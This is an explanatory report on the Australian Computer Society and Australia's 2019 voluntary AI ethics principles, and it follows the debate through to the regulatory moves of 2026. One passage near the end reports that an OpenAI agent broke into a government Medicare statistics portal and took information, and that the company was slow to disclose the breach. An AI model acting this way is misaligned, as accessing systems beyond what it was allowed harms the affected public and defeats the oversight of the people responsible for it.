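# The Australian Computer Society and Australia's 2019 AI Ethics Framework Consultation

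## What did the government propose in 2019, and what did it adopt?

The Australian Computer Society (ACS) is the professional association for people who work in computing in Australia. It certifies those who meet its standards of skill and professional conduct, though most people can work in the field without a certificate. The society also publishes a news outlet, Information Age.

In April 2019 the Australian government asked the public to comment on eight draft principles for a national artificial intelligence (AI) ethics framework. In November it published a revised set of eight that organisations could choose to follow. Data61, the data and digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO, wrote the draft. The Department of Industry, Innovation and Science, since renamed the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, paid for the work and ran the consultation.

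### From the 2018 budget to the consultation

The money for the ethics framework came from the federal budget of May 2018. The government put about A$29.9 million into growing the AI sector and supporting its responsible development, according to *Seeking feedback on ethics of artificial intelligence*, the press release that the industry minister, Karen Andrews, issued to open the consultation. InnovationAus, a technology policy news site, reported that the allocation also covered a national AI roadmap.

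Data61 did its groundwork during 2018. CSIRO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's page on the project, lists a steering committee from industry, government and community organisations, and workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth. The discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework*, came out on 5 April 2019. Its lead authors were Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019), and the department attached seven questions for the public:

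1. Are these the right principles, and is anything missing?
2. Do they sufficiently reflect the values of the Australian public?
3. If your organisation built or used an AI system on this basis, would it meet the needs of your customers and suppliers, and what other principles might they need?
4. Would the proposed tools let you put the principles into practice?
5. What other tools or support would you need?
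6. Do related fields have best-practice models that could serve as a template?
7. Which ethical issues has the paper not raised, and why do they matter?

None of the seven consultation questions was directly about whether the principles should be law. Respondents who wanted legislation could still argue for it when answering the questions about missing principles or further support.

Submissions closed on 31 May, eight weeks after the release, though the department seems not to have enforced the date strictly. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University lodged their joint *Submission—Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 7 June. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that the department received more than 130 written submissions and published the 116 whose authors agreed. The three researchers, from the University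 of Melbourne, analysed the 65 that dealt with challenging or appealing an automated decision. Industry associations and small and medium-sized firms supplied ten each, academics and large organisations nine each, and government bodies three.

### The eight draft principles

Dawson and colleagues defined AI broadly, as a collection of technologies that solve problems and perform tasks "without explicit guidance from a human being". This definition covered simple automated decision systems as well as machine learning. They excluded military uses and "general AI" comparable to human intelligence, which they did not expect by 2030. They aimed to apply existing law and long-standing ethical ideas to new technology rather than invent new ethics, and they worked largely from real cases.

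**Net benefits.** An AI system had to produce benefits for people greater than its costs. The discussion paper gave little guidance on how to calculate either, but its passage on Indigenous knowledge required counting the effects on the communities that supply the information, as well as the value of the application.

**Do no harm.** This principle ruled out designing any civilian AI system to harm or deceive people. Those who put a system into use only had to minimise any bad outcomes, so the principle allowed for some harm from use.

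Under the regulatory and legal compliance principle, a system had to comply with all relevant international, federal, state, territory and local obligations. These obligations already applied, so the principle created no new duty.

**Privacy protection.** Systems had to keep people's "private data" confidential and prevent breaches that could cause reputational, psychological, financial, professional or other harm. The accompanying case concerned health records that the government put online in 2016 with the names removed. Researchers found they could identify individuals by combining the records with other public information.

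**Fairness.** AI was not to result in unfair discrimination against individuals, communities or groups. Developers had to pay particular attention to training data, the examples a system learns from. Dawson and colleagues pointed to COMPAS, a program American judges use to assess the risk that a person will reoffend. Journalists had found that its errors unfairly placed black Americans in the higher-risk group.

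**Transparency and explainability.** People were to be told when an algorithm that affected them was in use and what information it used to make decisions. The discussion paper acknowledged that the inner workings of some systems are hard to explain, but argued that an organisation can still explain what data goes in, monitor what comes out and have someone review the effects.

Under the **contestability** principle, a person had to have an efficient way to challenge the use or output of an algorithm that affected them. In the paper's executive summary, this right arose whenever an algorithm "impacts a person", but in the chapter setting out the framework it arose only when the algorithm "significantly impacts" a person. The first wording is much broader and might cover even a film recommendation.

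**Accountability.** The people and organisations responsible for creating and implementing an algorithm should be identifiable and answerable for its impacts. The summary included the words "even if the impacts are unintended", which the later chapter left out.

Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) surveyed policies around the world in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* and thought the Australian draft was not very different from other lists of principles, especially Western ones. Contestability was the exception, as Lyons and colleagues knew of no earlier framework of the kind that made it a separate core principle.

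### The toolkit

"The principles provide goals to work towards, but goals alone are not enough," Dawson and colleagues wrote, and they offered nine kinds of tool for reaching them:

- impact assessments, open to audit, of a system's direct and indirect effects on people
- internal or external review by specialists
- risk assessments
- best-practice guidelines
- industry standards, including training and possibly certification
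- collaboration between industry and universities
- regular monitoring for accuracy, fairness and continued suitability
- recourse mechanisms, meaning avenues of appeal
- consultation with the public or with specialists

The risk assessment was the most developed part of *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework*. An organisation would rate each risk on two five-step scales, one for likelihood (from rare to almost certain) and one for consequence (from insignificant to critical), then read the overall risk level off a grid. A rare risk with critical consequences counted as high, and a likely one with major consequences as extreme. A second grid gave example consequence ratings. On contestability, a system that people opt into and can leave without help rated as insignificant, while one in wide public use with few or no staff to hear appeals rated as major. The paper called the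 assessment a preliminary guide and warned that severe repercussions for a single person would still count as major or critical.

The passage on industry standards is the most relevant to a body like the ACS. The authors observed that doctors answer to medical bodies and that electricians and plumbers need certification, but that data science had no agreed accreditation or standards. They thought standards could have "a large positive impact" there. They mentioned Data Governance Australia, an industry body then examining data principles, and a proposal by the Chief Scientist, Alan Finkel, for voluntary certification of ethical AI by qualified experts. They did not propose requiring a licence to design algorithms.

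### What changed by November

The government published its AI Ethics Principles on 7 November 2019. It has edited the wording since, so the comparison below uses the text that Computerworld's *Banks, Telstra and Microsoft sign up for AI ethics ‘trial’* reproduced at the launch.

| Draft, April 2019 | Adopted, November 2019 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Generates net-benefits | Human, social and environmental wellbeing | No comparison of benefits with costs; society and the environment added |
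| Do no harm | No separate principle | Dropped |
| Regulatory and legal compliance | No separate principle | Dropped |
| Privacy protection | Privacy protection and security | Privacy rights and data security in place of keeping "private data" confidential |
| Fairness | Fairness | Inclusion and accessibility added; sentence on training data removed |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Notice of significant impacts only; people can also find out when they are dealing with an AI system |
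| Contestability | Contestability | Covers significant impacts on communities, groups and the environment as well as on a person; process to be "timely" |
| Accountability | Accountability | Covers each phase of a system's life; human oversight added |
| None | Human-centred values | New: respect for human rights, diversity and individual autonomy |
| None | Reliability and safety | New: systems should work reliably for their intended purpose |

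Information Age's *AI ethics framework being put to the test* described the new list as varying "slightly" from the old one, which had more directly demanded net benefits, no harm and compliance with regulation. That is fair for five of the eight headings, but the loss of "do no harm" was a change of substance. The heading that seems to replace it, reliability and safety, does not by itself cover a system that works exactly as intended but hurts people because the intention is bad. The explanatory notes fill part of the gap. In the current version of the Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019), the notes warn against "unreasonable safety risks" and, under human-centred values, rule out deception and unfair manipulation that threaten a person's autonomy. The principles no longer include a plain rule against designing civilian AI to harm people.

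The wording also changed from "must", which appeared in seven of the eight draft principles, to "should", which appears in every adopted principle. Neither version had legal force, so the change removed no enforceable rights, but "should" better matched the document's status.

Some provisions did not become more general. The adopted version let a community contest a system, while the draft had mentioned only a person. Under the adopted notes on contestability, there should be enough access to the algorithm's information and inferences to make a challenge effective. The notes also kept the draft's requirement that people be told what information an algorithm uses, but as advice to disclose the key factors in a decision.

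The government said little about why it made these changes. Salinger Privacy (2019), a consultancy that had joined in a critical submission, quoted the department as saying that it had analysed the submissions with help from experts in business, universities and community groups, and that this had enabled it to develop the revised set. Neither this account nor the ministerial release at the launch explains the individual changes.

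Some of the changes match what respondents wanted. CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial*, a report in a marketing trade publication, said the responses largely supported a principles-based approach. Respondents also asked for a flexible framework open to revision, more emphasis on security, practical guidance on applying the principles, and consideration of supplementary regulation. The government added security to the title of the privacy principle, although Communications Alliance, a telecommunications industry group, had wanted a separate principle for it. The government also dropped the phrase "private data". Salinger Privacy and its co-signatories had objected that the phrase did not reflect privacy law, but it is not known whether their objection led to the change.

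### What "voluntary" meant

In the Australian Government's launch release, *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, the minister's office wrote, "The principles are voluntary and complement existing AI obligations and regulations." Organisations faced no penalty for ignoring the principles, but they still had to follow privacy and anti-discrimination law when using AI. Legal compliance may have been dropped from the list of principles because it is not voluntary.

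Dawson and colleagues had taken a similar position in April. They wrote that their principles could form the groundwork for more specific codes, laws or regulation but were "intended as a guide only", and that an ethical framework alone would not ensure safe and ethical AI. They also reported that people they consulted feared over-regulation would drive innovation offshore and favour large multinationals over smaller Australian firms.

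In November the government said the framework might need supplementary regulations, depending on the risks of different applications. New regulations should be introduced only where there were "clear regulatory gaps" that the market had failed to address, which put the burden of proof on whoever wanted them. The Private Sector, Public World blog post *If society seeks or needs responsible development and use of AI technologies*, written by someone who had made a submission, quotes this passage and strongly objects to it.

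The department set no penalties but told organisations to expect benefits from adopting the principles. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) lists these benefits, among them public trust and customer loyalty to services that use AI. The principles were also voluntary inside government. APS Academy's *AI Ethics principles*, a training page for Australian public servants, calls them "high-level guidance" to consider when making decisions about AI at work.

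Five companies agreed at the launch to test the principles: National Australia Bank (NAB), the Commonwealth Bank, the telecommunications company Telstra, Microsoft, and Flamingo AI, which made AI assistant software. The government wanted to see whether the principles would "deliver practical benefits and translate into real world solutions". NAB's chief data officer, Glenda Crisp, hoped to learn how the bank could use AI ethically to improve its services. Telstra's chief data officer, Noel Jarrett, looked forward to learning from the other participants. The number seems to have grown later, since Business Chief's *CBA is testing the federal government's AI ethics principles* lists the Commonwealth Bank among six organisations working with the government.

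## What did the ACS say about the framework?

No submission to the 2019 consultation in the ACS's own name has been found. The society may have sent one, since more than a dozen responses never appeared on the department's website. There is currently no text that shows its view of the eight draft principles, enforcement or certifying the people who build AI.

The ACS's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) covers July 2019 to June 2020. In it, the society's Technical Advisory Board, a panel of expert volunteers, listed four submissions to governments. They dealt with financial and regulatory technology, the sharing of federal government data, the national cyber security strategy, and privacy in Western Australia. The AI consultation had closed a month before the reporting year began, so the list would not include a response to it.

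But the government published its final principles in the middle of the reporting year, and the board listed nothing on those either. The board's four position papers were about the national health record system, the 2018 encryption law, the security of connected devices in smart cities, and the COVIDSafe contact-tracing app.

The ACS had contact with people involved in the framework. Karen Andrews, the minister who opened the consultation, launched an ACS report on machine-learning patents and met the society to discuss technology policy. Stefan Hajkowicz of Data61, one of the discussion paper's eight authors, appeared on *Create Disrupt Change*, a series of very short programmes that Sky News ran in the second half of 2019 under an ACS media partnership. The society could have passed on its views in conversation, which a list of submissions would not show.

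### Data Governance Australia and the Future AI Forum

The closest thing to an ACS response is an article on an ACS web address, written by Data Governance Australia. *Artificial Intelligence, Australia’s Ethics Framework*, dated 9 July 2019, reported that Data Governance Australia had taken part in the Future AI Forum, hosted by the consultancy KPMG. The forum's members sent the government a joint submission on the discussion paper. Data Governance Australia described them only as "a cross section of interested parties".

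The web address is misleading about who was speaking. Data Governance Australia was founded in 2016 to set industry standards for collecting, using and managing data. On 18 September, ten weeks after the article and more than three months after the consultation closed, the ACS (2019) announced that it was buying the body. Until then, Data Governance Australia had belonged to the Australian Alliance of Data Leadership, according to Mumbrella's *ADMA acquired by Australian Computer Society*.

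iTnews' *Australian Computer Society buys rivals to target data* described the purchase as a takeover of groups that had competed with the ACS. The society's president, Yohan Ramasundara, told the outlet that the associations would live on, though ACS committees might take over their work in time. In July 2019, then, the article gave the view of a separate organisation, and keeping it online after the purchase did not turn it into ACS policy.

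The forum discussed what organisations that develop and use AI can do in the context of standards and regulations. It also discussed what they should do to keep their "social license to operate" (the public's acceptance of their activities), "assuming an inevitable delay between development and legislation".

The forum seems to have expected legislation to arrive late, and to have asked how organisations should behave in the meantime. This bears on whether voluntary principles were enough, because on this reading voluntary good conduct covers the period before legislation arrives. The government was more sceptical of new law in November, but Data Governance Australia did not ask for one in its article either.

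It then listed eight "themes worth considering", each in a single line with no supporting argument. They are closer to discussion prompts than to policy positions, but several point to weaknesses in the draft principles.

The first theme was the difficulty of putting principles into practice, which the discussion paper's toolkit was meant to help with. Another was that organisations need "proactive and transparent strategies for remedy". The draft contestability principle did not cover what should happen when a challenge succeeds. For example, if a lender finds that faulty data led it to refuse someone a loan, it could reverse the decision, pay compensation, or look for other customers affected by the same fault. "Proactive" suggests that the organisation should decide how it will respond before anyone complains.

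The ACS said that "victims should not bear the sole onus of contesting AI". Under the draft framework, people affected by an algorithm's decision would have to suspect that it was wrong, and have the time and money to contest it.

A case in the discussion paper shows the difficulty. Dawson and colleagues described how the Houston school district in Texas used an AI system to assess teachers and fire some of them. The software was proprietary and its workings were hidden. The teachers' union challenged its use in court, and the district settled and stopped using it. A dismissed teacher acting alone would have found it much harder to get that result.

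Data Governance Australia did not say who should share the burden. Regulators or unions could take some of it, as could the organisations themselves if they checked their systems without waiting for complaints. The wider contestability principle adopted in November addresses this slightly, though nothing shows that the forum's submission prompted the change.

One theme was how regulation can "adequately reflect values", but the article offered no answer. A related theme was the need for broader representation to confirm that AI ethics reflects national values. The department had asked respondents that question, but the people who answer government discussion papers are not a cross-section of the Australian public. Industry associations and companies are far more likely to have staff whose job is to write submissions. The forum was also a group of interested parties, so its submission could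 not provide the broader representation it called for.

The forum also wanted AI to deliver "shared prosperity beyond net benefit". This is a fair criticism of the draft's net-benefits principle, which a system could satisfy even if a few companies collected most of the benefits and other people bore the costs. The wellbeing principle that replaced it did not set a rule for sharing the gains either.

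The list ended with a call for "a proactive plan to re-skill workers displaced by AI". Dawson and colleagues had written that an ethical approach requires helping people who lose out from automation to change careers, and that acting early improves their chances of avoiding unemployment. However, none of their eight principles covered retraining. It is perhaps hard to fit into principles for individual AI systems, because the developer of one system cannot plan for a whole workforce. The plan the forum wanted would need governments and employers.

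The remaining theme was public education, including data and privacy literacy, as a way to build trust.

Data Governance Australia also set the consultation beside the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy countries. Australia had recently signed up to them with more than 40 other countries. They have five headings:

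- inclusive growth, sustainable development and wellbeing
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Contestability had its own heading in the Australian draft but does not in the OECD principles. The OECD also gave governments separate advice on investment, skills, the policy environment and international cooperation. This advice included preparing for labour market changes, which is close to the forum's point about retraining.

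Data Governance Australia ended the article with its own view, asking why ethics had not been more central to the way organisations govern data in general. It urged them to start discussing this "without delay", adding, "Just because we can doesn't mean we should." It did not mention penalties for organisations that ignored this advice.

### Chris Rees on the people who build AI

The forum's themes were mostly about organisations and the people their systems affect. Chris Rees, president of the British Computer Society, made the case for setting standards for the people who build AI in a 2018 interview in Information Age. Like the ACS, the British society is a professional body that certifies IT workers. Rees was touring Australia and had just given a talk, "Ethics in AI and IT", at the ACS's premises in Sydney.

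Rees said that people who build AI systems "should be qualified, and they should be ethical". Everyone who joins the British society has to sign up to an ethical code, and Rees believed that part of the organisation's duty to society was to make sure practitioners are qualified, expert and ethical.

Rees did not think AI changed the basic rules of responsibility. Someone who hurts a person with an AI tool, such as a self-driving vehicle, is liable just as they would be without it. He admitted that working out who is liable can be difficult, but said "we have to be able to do that". Part of this problem was later addressed by the draft accountability principle, under which the people and organisations responsible for an algorithm should be identifiable.

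Rees's approach places the duty on individual professionals, whereas the draft principles mostly set requirements for AI systems and for how organisations use them. A professional code still applies to its members when they change employers. Its weakness is that it binds only those who join a professional society, and the interview does not report Rees as saying that membership should be compulsory.

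Professional societies also have an interest in this argument, because more demand for qualified people means more work for the bodies that assess them. The ACS earned A$41.7 million of its A$49.8 million income in 2019–20 under the heading "professional standards". That broad heading probably includes the society's skills assessments for migrants, so certification may account for only a small part of the money. Rees may still be right about qualifications, but the society's interest is a reason to want evidence that certified developers build safer or fairer systems, and he offered none in the interview.

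The view was his own. The ACS provided the venue and its news outlet reported what he said, but neither amounts to an endorsement. He spoke the year before the discussion paper came out, so he was not commenting on it. He knew that the 2018 budget had set aside money for an ethics framework, and he welcomed such initiatives, saying that such a framework "requires serious effort".

### The ACS's AI ethics committee

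When the discussion paper appeared, the ACS had had its own AI ethics committee for almost a year and a half. The ACS (2017) announced the members on 24 October 2017, as part of a reorganisation that created three advisory boards with specialist committees under them. It had called for volunteers in June, and 96 people applied for places across the committees. The AI ethics committee came under the Technical Advisory Board. A separate Ethics Committee answered to the board responsible for professional standards, so the society handled the ethics of AI separately from the conduct of its members.

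The first committee had ten members. Peter Leonard, a technology lawyer, chaired it, and the other members were Hussein Abbass, Rosalyn Bell, Shlomo Berkovsky, Richard Lucas, Maurice Pagnucco, Simeon Simoff, Chris Vien, Toby Walsh and Kimberlee Weatherall. According to biographies on a later ACS web page, *Artificial intelligence Ethics Committee*, Weatherall is a law professor at the University of Sydney, and Pagnucco, Simoff and Walsh are computing academics.

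All of the ten except Lucas and Vien were still on the committee in the 2019–20 annual report, so those eight were very probably members during the consultation. Katie Payten, Kelvin Ross and Rob Nicolls had joined them by the time of the report.

The committee's job was to advise the ACS. Anthony Wong, the president in 2017, spoke of volunteers "informing ACS positions on the future", and according to the 2020 annual report, the advisory boards and their committees most often drove the society's policy responses. If the ACS had answered the discussion paper, this committee would have been the obvious one to draft the reply, but its advice would have become the society's position only once the ACS adopted it.

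ACS's *Artificial Intelligence & Ethics Committee Members*, a page from 2023 or after, describes the committee in much grander terms, giving its primary mission as establishing "guidelines, principles, and frameworks that govern" the development and use of AI in Australia. The ACS has no power to govern AI across the country, and the later wording doesn't show what the committee was doing in 2019. The society has since added an AI in Society Committee, which examines the effects of AI on individuals, organisations and communities, according to ACS's *AI in Society Committee*.

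Members of the committee were active around the time of the government's announcement. The Technical Advisory Board ran six masterclasses on AI, starting on 12 November 2019, five days after the final principles came out. Leonard and Weatherall led one on data governance. Ed Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, took part in another on human rights, law and ethics. The annual report lists only titles and speakers, so it is unclear whether anyone discussed the government's principles.

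Walsh is the only committee member with a documented part in the discussion paper. Dawson and colleagues named him first among the four expert reviewers they thanked by name. The ACS appointed him to the committee in October 2017 and still listed him as a member in 2019–20, so he was almost certainly on it when the paper came out in April 2019.

The acknowledgements, however, list Walsh's affiliations as Data61 and the University of New South Wales, not the ACS. He led a research group at Data61, so he was a colleague of the authors as well as a reviewer. Reviewing a draft does not commit anyone to its conclusions, and his part in the paper is not evidence that the ACS approved of it.

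## Were voluntary principles enough?

Few people in 2019 denied that AI could do harm, but there was disagreement about whether existing law would deal with it and who should have to prove their case before the government wrote new rules.

### The arguments in 2019

Supporters of the voluntary approach started from the law Australia already had. Communications Alliance (2019), the telecommunications industry group, wanted the government to study how existing regulation could accommodate AI before creating new rules, which might add "unnecessary complexity and cost". It thought the government should intervene only after "a proven failure of markets". The government announced a very similar test for new regulation that November.

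ACCAN, a consumer group for phone and internet users, disagreed. It told the department that existing human rights law and regulation could not fully protect people from unethical behaviour, and that the ethical use of AI needed its own compliance and enforcement procedures. The Law Council of Australia (2019), which represents the legal profession, called for "an enforceable, rights-based foundation", effective oversight and clarity about who is liable.

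The market-failure test is also hard to apply in practice, because people can't complain about an algorithm if they don't know that one made the decision. A market can therefore fail for years without anyone being able to prove it. Telling people when an algorithm is used would help, but that was also voluntary under the 2019 principles.

Roger Clarke, a consultant and long-standing board member of the Australian Privacy Foundation, invoked the precautionary principle in *Submission re AI Report* (Clarke, 2019), which he wrote in a personal capacity. Under this principle, if people suspect an action of causing harm and there is no scientific consensus that it is harmless, the burden of proof falls on those taking the action. He thought AI made existing laws "ambiguous and ineffective", and he called the apparent reliance on self-regulation "at best quaint, and at worst disingenuous".

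Clarke's rule would be far too strict if it applied to every AI system. Communications Alliance gave the examples of software that adjusts a phone camera's exposure and software that learns to use radio spectrum efficiently. The rule makes more sense for systems that decide who gets credit or medical care. The government later made a similar distinction when it proposed stricter duties for high-risk uses.

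Another argument for voluntary principles was that the technology was changing too fast for legislation. Communications Alliance urged the government not to be "overly prescriptive at this early stage". Clarke partly agreed, since he thought the problems were "far too poorly understood" for detailed protections in statute. He preferred co-regulation, in which industry typically drafts the detailed rules and the law makes them binding. This is a good answer to the argument about speed, because rules can be easy to revise as technology changes and still be enforceable.

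The minister, Karen Andrews, said the government had to work with business as AI became more common, and that the principles "encourage organisations to strive for the best outcomes for Australia", InnovationAus reported. The company trials fitted this cooperative approach because firms could learn what worked before anyone faced a penalty for mistakes.

Paul Shetler, a former head of the government's Digital Transformation Office, told the same outlet that the principles were "a PR move" full of undefined jargon. "No-one is going to say that what they're doing is bad for society," he said. He had a point, because a company can sign up to "wellbeing" without changing its products. But making the same words compulsory would not make them clearer, and companies could be punished without knowing what they should have done. His complaint mainly supports giving specific instructions, which a voluntary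 guide can also contain.

Communications Alliance had made a milder version of the same complaint about the draft, and suggested starting with guidelines for particular sectors. It also raised two problems that would matter much more in a law than in a guide. Someone who releases an open-source model cannot know everything others will do with it, so the group wanted accountability limited to reasonably foreseeable impacts. It also doubted that outside experts could review a system properly, because the owners would be reluctant to show them valuable intellectual property. The second problem is arguably a reason for regulation, since a regulator, unlike a voluntary reviewer, can have legal powers to demand access.

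Clarke also scored the draft against 50 principles he had extracted from about 30 earlier documents. By his count, it covered 12 of them, or 24 per cent, while the European Commission's guidelines scored 74 per cent. The European guidelines were not binding either, so the comparison has little bearing on enforcement.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's automated system rejects a woman's loan application because its data wrongly shows a missed payment. Under the contestability principle, the bank should have a timely process for challenging the outcome if it significantly affects her. According to the notes, what counts as "significant" depends on the context, but a loan refusal would normally qualify. Even Communications Alliance, which wanted minor impacts excluded, named finance as an area where an algorithm's impact is obviously substantial.

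She would need enough access to the data and the system's inferences to find the mistake. The Australian Government's notes also call for effective oversight, with appropriate use of human judgement, when a decision significantly affects someone's rights. To follow this advice, the bank could tell her that an algorithm was involved and which factors counted most, correct the payment record, and have an employee look at the application again, but it would not have to approve the loan. The notes do not define "timely", so a bank could take months and still say it had complied.

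If the bank does none of this, it faces no penalty under the principles. The government gave no agency the job of hearing complaints about them, and she cannot use them to force a review.

Existing privacy law generally allows her to see the personal information the bank holds about her and ask for corrections, and anti-discrimination law prohibits refusing her credit because of her sex or race. Neither gives her a general right to have a person reconsider the decision. If the data is accurate but the system weighs it badly, she may have no legal claim.

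Financial regulators can also put pressure on the bank. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of financial institutions, reviewed banks, insurers and retirement funds in late 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026), the regulator found that they were struggling to keep their information security in step with AI threats and relied too much on outside AI vendors. It said it would act against companies that failed to control cybersecurity threats. The regulator can enforce this under existing powers, but fixing a bank's security would not reopen her application.

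A professional code applies to the people who built the system. ACS's *Professional competence, confidence and conduct* warns members that breaching the society's Code of Professional Ethics or Code of Professional Conduct may lead to disciplinary proceedings. Honesty is one of the values in the current ethics code, which dates from 2023. If the bank's lead developer was an ACS member who knew the payment data was unreliable and hid the problem, the society could discipline them.

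But disciplining the developer would not get the applicant her loan, and the society cannot discipline the bank or developers who aren't members. ACS (2026) put its size at over 41,000 technology professionals and the government's 2030 goal at 1.2 million tech workers. The code might still prevent some harm if the prospect of discipline makes a developer speak up before the bank starts using the system.

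### Evidence from people who used the principles

The companies that agreed to test the principles could have shown whether voluntary guidance changes anything. The government has placed case studies in the National Library's Trove archive, but there is no known independent assessment of the trials. Because the companies were volunteers and most were large, even good results would reveal little about a small firm that had never read the principles.

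CSIRO produced more detailed evidence. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers between February and April 2021. They sent a call for participants around the organisation, then asked those who took part to recommend others. Twelve were team or group leaders. Each person received a summary of the eight principles, picked the three or four most relevant to their work, and explained how they dealt with them. The median interview length was about 37 minutes, and three reviewers independently checked the analysis.

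The participants often found that the principles conflicted. Protecting sensitive data could make a model less useful, and a model that was easy to explain could be less accurate. One participant described choosing a model with slightly lower performance because the better one would be harder to explain. Sanderson and colleagues thought developers should not have to settle such conflicts alone.

One participant said that organisations often didn't publish source code, although doing so would help transparency, because preparing and maintaining it costs money and publication usually reduces its commercial value. Voluntary principles are weakest in this situation, because an organisation that follows them bears the cost and its competitors don't have to.

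The participants understood contestability as letting the user of a system overrule its recommendation. In the loan example, the user would be a bank employee, so a bank could satisfy this definition without giving the applicant a way to appeal. The participants disagreed about accountability. Some held developers and users equally responsible, while others thought developers could not be held accountable for uses they did not control.

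Participants also reported that a lack of governance and regulation made the reliability and safety principle harder to apply, and they suggested industry standards and certification for robotic systems. Some developers evidently wanted to know what standard they had to meet, which suggests that rules can help developers as well as burden them.

The study's participants all worked for one public research agency and were describing their own conduct. The researchers did not compare them with people who had never seen the principles, so the interviews cannot show that the principles changed anyone's behaviour. The interviews also took place before the release of ChatGPT, and are best read as a record of early practice.

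Schleiger, Robinson and Hajkowicz co-wrote both the 2019 discussion paper and the interview study, which ends by saying that principles alone do "not guarantee ethical AI". Sanderson and colleagues suggested adding professional codes and regulation, along with legal accountability that gives users redress for negligence.

The 2025 Responsible AI Index found a similar gap between agreement and practice. According to the law firm Maddocks, 78 per cent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29 per cent had implemented responsible AI practices. Better guidance would help organisations that lacked the skills, but probably not those that didn't make the effort, and the figures do not show how many were in each group.

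### Mandatory rules, proposed and dropped

In January 2024 the ACS welcomed a federal government proposal for a risk-based approach to regulating AI, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses (*Federal government makes important step in embracing AI*, 2024). The government had just made the proposal in response to its 2023 consultation on safe and responsible AI. Josh Griggs, then the society's interim chief executive, wanted "regulation that's fit for purpose" and "well designed legislation", along with support for industry and training for workers. He added that the society had stressed consistent and coordinated regulation in its submission to the consultation.

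The ACS therefore accepted that legislation had a role. In its release, it did not say which uses of AI should face binding rules, and it did not mention the 2019 principles.

In September 2024 the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten guardrails for all organisations. It also opened a four-week consultation on making guardrails mandatory in high-risk settings (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The mandatory guardrails would require organisations to assess and manage risks, test their systems and keep people in control. Ed Husic, by then the industry minister, said the days of a permissive view of AI were "well and truly over", according to InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI*.

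Abbott (2024) reported in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* that the proposal included a right to challenge automated decisions. The refused loan applicant could have used such a right if the final rules classed lending as high-risk.

The technology industry groups the Australian Information Industry Association and the Tech Council of Australia welcomed the guardrails, so industry did not uniformly oppose binding rules. ACCAN's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* supported mandatory duties across the economy that would apply before any harm occurred. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) warned of harms that current regulation might not adequately remedy. There is no known ACS statement on the proposal from that time.

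The society spoke up when the guardrails were at risk. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing them while the government reviewed existing rules for gaps. The Commission thought technology-specific regulation should be a "last resort", according to Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for light touch regulation on AI*.

ACS (2025) agreed with the Commission that regulation should be technology-neutral, but objected to the pause. Griggs, now the permanent chief executive, said delay could undermine public confidence and leave industry "in limbo". He wanted "clear, risk-based rules", with regulation evolving "in parallel with technology, not in its wake". This is the clearest rejection of waiting among the ACS statements on record. The society did not specify which legal duties it wanted or what penalties should apply.

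On 21 October 2025 the government replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with six practices. National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) lists them as:

- decide who is accountable
- understand impacts and plan accordingly
- measure and manage risks
- share essential information
- test and monitor
- maintain human control

The new guidance also updates the 2019 principles, which the government's web page now describes in the past tense. Contestability is not among the guidance's six practices. In his ACS article *Australia's AI moment* (2025), Mark Pedersen, vice chair of the society's AI and ethics committee, presented the guidance to members as a practical framework for responsible adoption. The article did not set ACS policy.

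In its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, the government abandoned the mandatory guardrails, according to *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, a commentary on the University of Melbourne's website. Existing laws would remain the foundation, and regulators would handle AI harms in their own areas. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that a new AI Safety Institute would test AI systems and advise regulators.

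Four months after objecting to a pause, the ACS welcomed a plan that dropped the guardrails. ACS's *Australia's New National AI Plan* (2025) listed nine highlights and asked for more investment in skills, but did not mention the guardrails.

### The turn to legislation in 2026

The government changed course again in July 2026. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department and declared an end to the case-by-case approach. The opposition said these changes would just create more bureaucracy, according to FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026). Albanese also promised legislated standards for AI.

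The ACS welcomed both the office and the standards. Its president, Beau Tydd, wanted money for skills and professional development as well as regulation, and warned against "sophisticated governance architecture" without people able to run it. A week later, ACS's *Shaping AI = Skilling Our People* (2026) argued that regulation, infrastructure and investment would not be enough on their own, and asked the government to fund accredited short courses on a large scale.

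By then an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website. On 18 June it took information from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and later apologised for the breach and its slow response. In November it was still unclear whether the breach was illegal under Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). That uncertainty casts some doubt on the claim that existing law was enough, although Albanese described the direct effects as minor.

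On 10 November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke mandatory safety and security rules, refused independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute, or failed to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

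The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One was to consider reforming criminal law, possibly with a new offence for a company whose AI model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. A "reasonable steps" test would partly answer Communications Alliance's 2019 objection that developers cannot foresee every use of their work.

The planned standards would apply to frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. They would probably not cover a bank's own credit-scoring system, so the refused loan applicant would still depend on existing law and the bank's goodwill.

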